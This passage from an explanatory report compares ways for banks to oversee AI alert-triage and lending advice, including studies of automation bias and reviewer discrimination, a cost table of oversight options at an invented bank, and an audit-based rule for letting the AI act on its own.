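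Newer evidence suggests that people still rely too much on wrong advice, though the effect is sometimes small. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviews of debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. When the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw its recommendations generally did slightly worse than those who didn't. Bono's experiment with security analysts found a much larger gap.

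### Overseers with biases of their own

Reviewers can also reject good advice because of their own preferences. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

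The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending to them, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

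The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs about equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, but with the generic AI they favoured men instead, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove their existing nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and their own preferences still influenced their choices. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. However, the researchers did not test the AI on a separate group of applicants, so its advice may have been better than a real lender could expect.

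The experiment did not cover security decisions, but similar biases could lead a fraud analyst to release a held payment for a customer who seems respectable and freeze the account of another with the same transaction history. A course on automation bias would not address this and might encourage the analyst to override the AI more often. The bank should compare overrides across customer groups and give staff clear grounds for overriding, which participants in follow-up interviews also requested.

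### Training and the alternatives

A bank can reduce errors without making its reviewers better at catching them. The table below compares the options at the invented bank, starting from a 10% random sample of closures and a 50% catch rate. It counts wrongful containments only among the 198 harmless alerts that the AI already escalates each day.

| Change | Attacks missed a year | Wrongful containments a day | Main drawback |
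|---|---|---|---|
| None | 347 | 20 | Most wrong closures go unnoticed |
| Train reviewers | 336 | 10 | The benefit may fade |
| Recheck half of the closures | 274 | 20 | About 24 more hours of work a day |
| Hide the AI's verdict during rechecks | 335 | 20 | Many more false alarms |
| Use a better model | 139 | 20 | It may still fail on new attacks |
| Add an independent automated check | 274 | 20 | It may share the AI's blind spots |
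| Narrow the permissions for containment | 347 | 20, but with less harm from each | Slower response to some real attacks |

The better model here misses 2% of real attacks instead of 5%, without escalating more harmless alerts. Ndichu and colleagues report that production systems are typically meant to miss fewer than 2%. They also cite alert-screening software that cut false positives by 53% on a company's logs. But few of the systems in their survey had been tested in real operations, and a bank that buys its AI may have little control over the model.

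The automated check examines every closed alert and replaces the random sample. The table assumes the check sends reviewers half of the wrongly closed attacks and 2% of the harmless closures, or about 36 alerts a day. By reviewing these alerts, they catch as many attacks as they would by rechecking about 890 random closures. Training also becomes more valuable, because an 80% catch rate would reduce missed attacks from 274 to 219.

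AI can be more consistent than people in some kinds of checking. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk investments, while language models endorsed almost none. The human advisers were also much more likely to suppress a warning when an investor pressured them. These figures cover only high-risk cases, so they do not show how often the models warned against sound investments.

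Interface changes are inexpensive, but their effects are hard to predict. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations or confidence levels, and Chowdhury and Tanvir note that researchers have rarely tested how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate. A bank should test a new screen on cases with deliberately planted errors before giving it to everyone.

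Narrower permissions limit the harm from a mistake even if nobody notices it. They are the safest first step for payments servers and administrators' accounts.

A bank could also decide what the AI may do alone by auditing its past decisions. Deng proposes allowing automatic action within a range of scores only if:

*U* + *L* × *age* ≤ limit

Here *U* is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from random audits, *L* is how quickly the bank assumes that rate could rise, and *age* is the average age of the audited cases. If 3,000 audits find no errors, the 95% upper estimate is about 0.1%. If the rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a week and the audited cases average five weeks old, the total is 0.15%. The AI could therefore act alone under a limit of 0.2% but not under one of 0.12%. Deng's full method needs more audits because it also corrects for testing many score ranges repeatedly.

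Deng tested the method on three sets of past transactions, using simulated audits. Assuming the error rate did not change, software could handle 67% to 84% of cases, and people still reviewed 24% to 46% once audits were counted. Running too few audits delayed automation, while running too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save.

The method depends on auditors recognising mistakes. If they catch only half of the AI's wrong closures, they will report about half the true error rate, and the bank may let the AI act alone when it should not. The bank should train its auditors first, because their mistakes could affect thousands of alerts that no one else will review.
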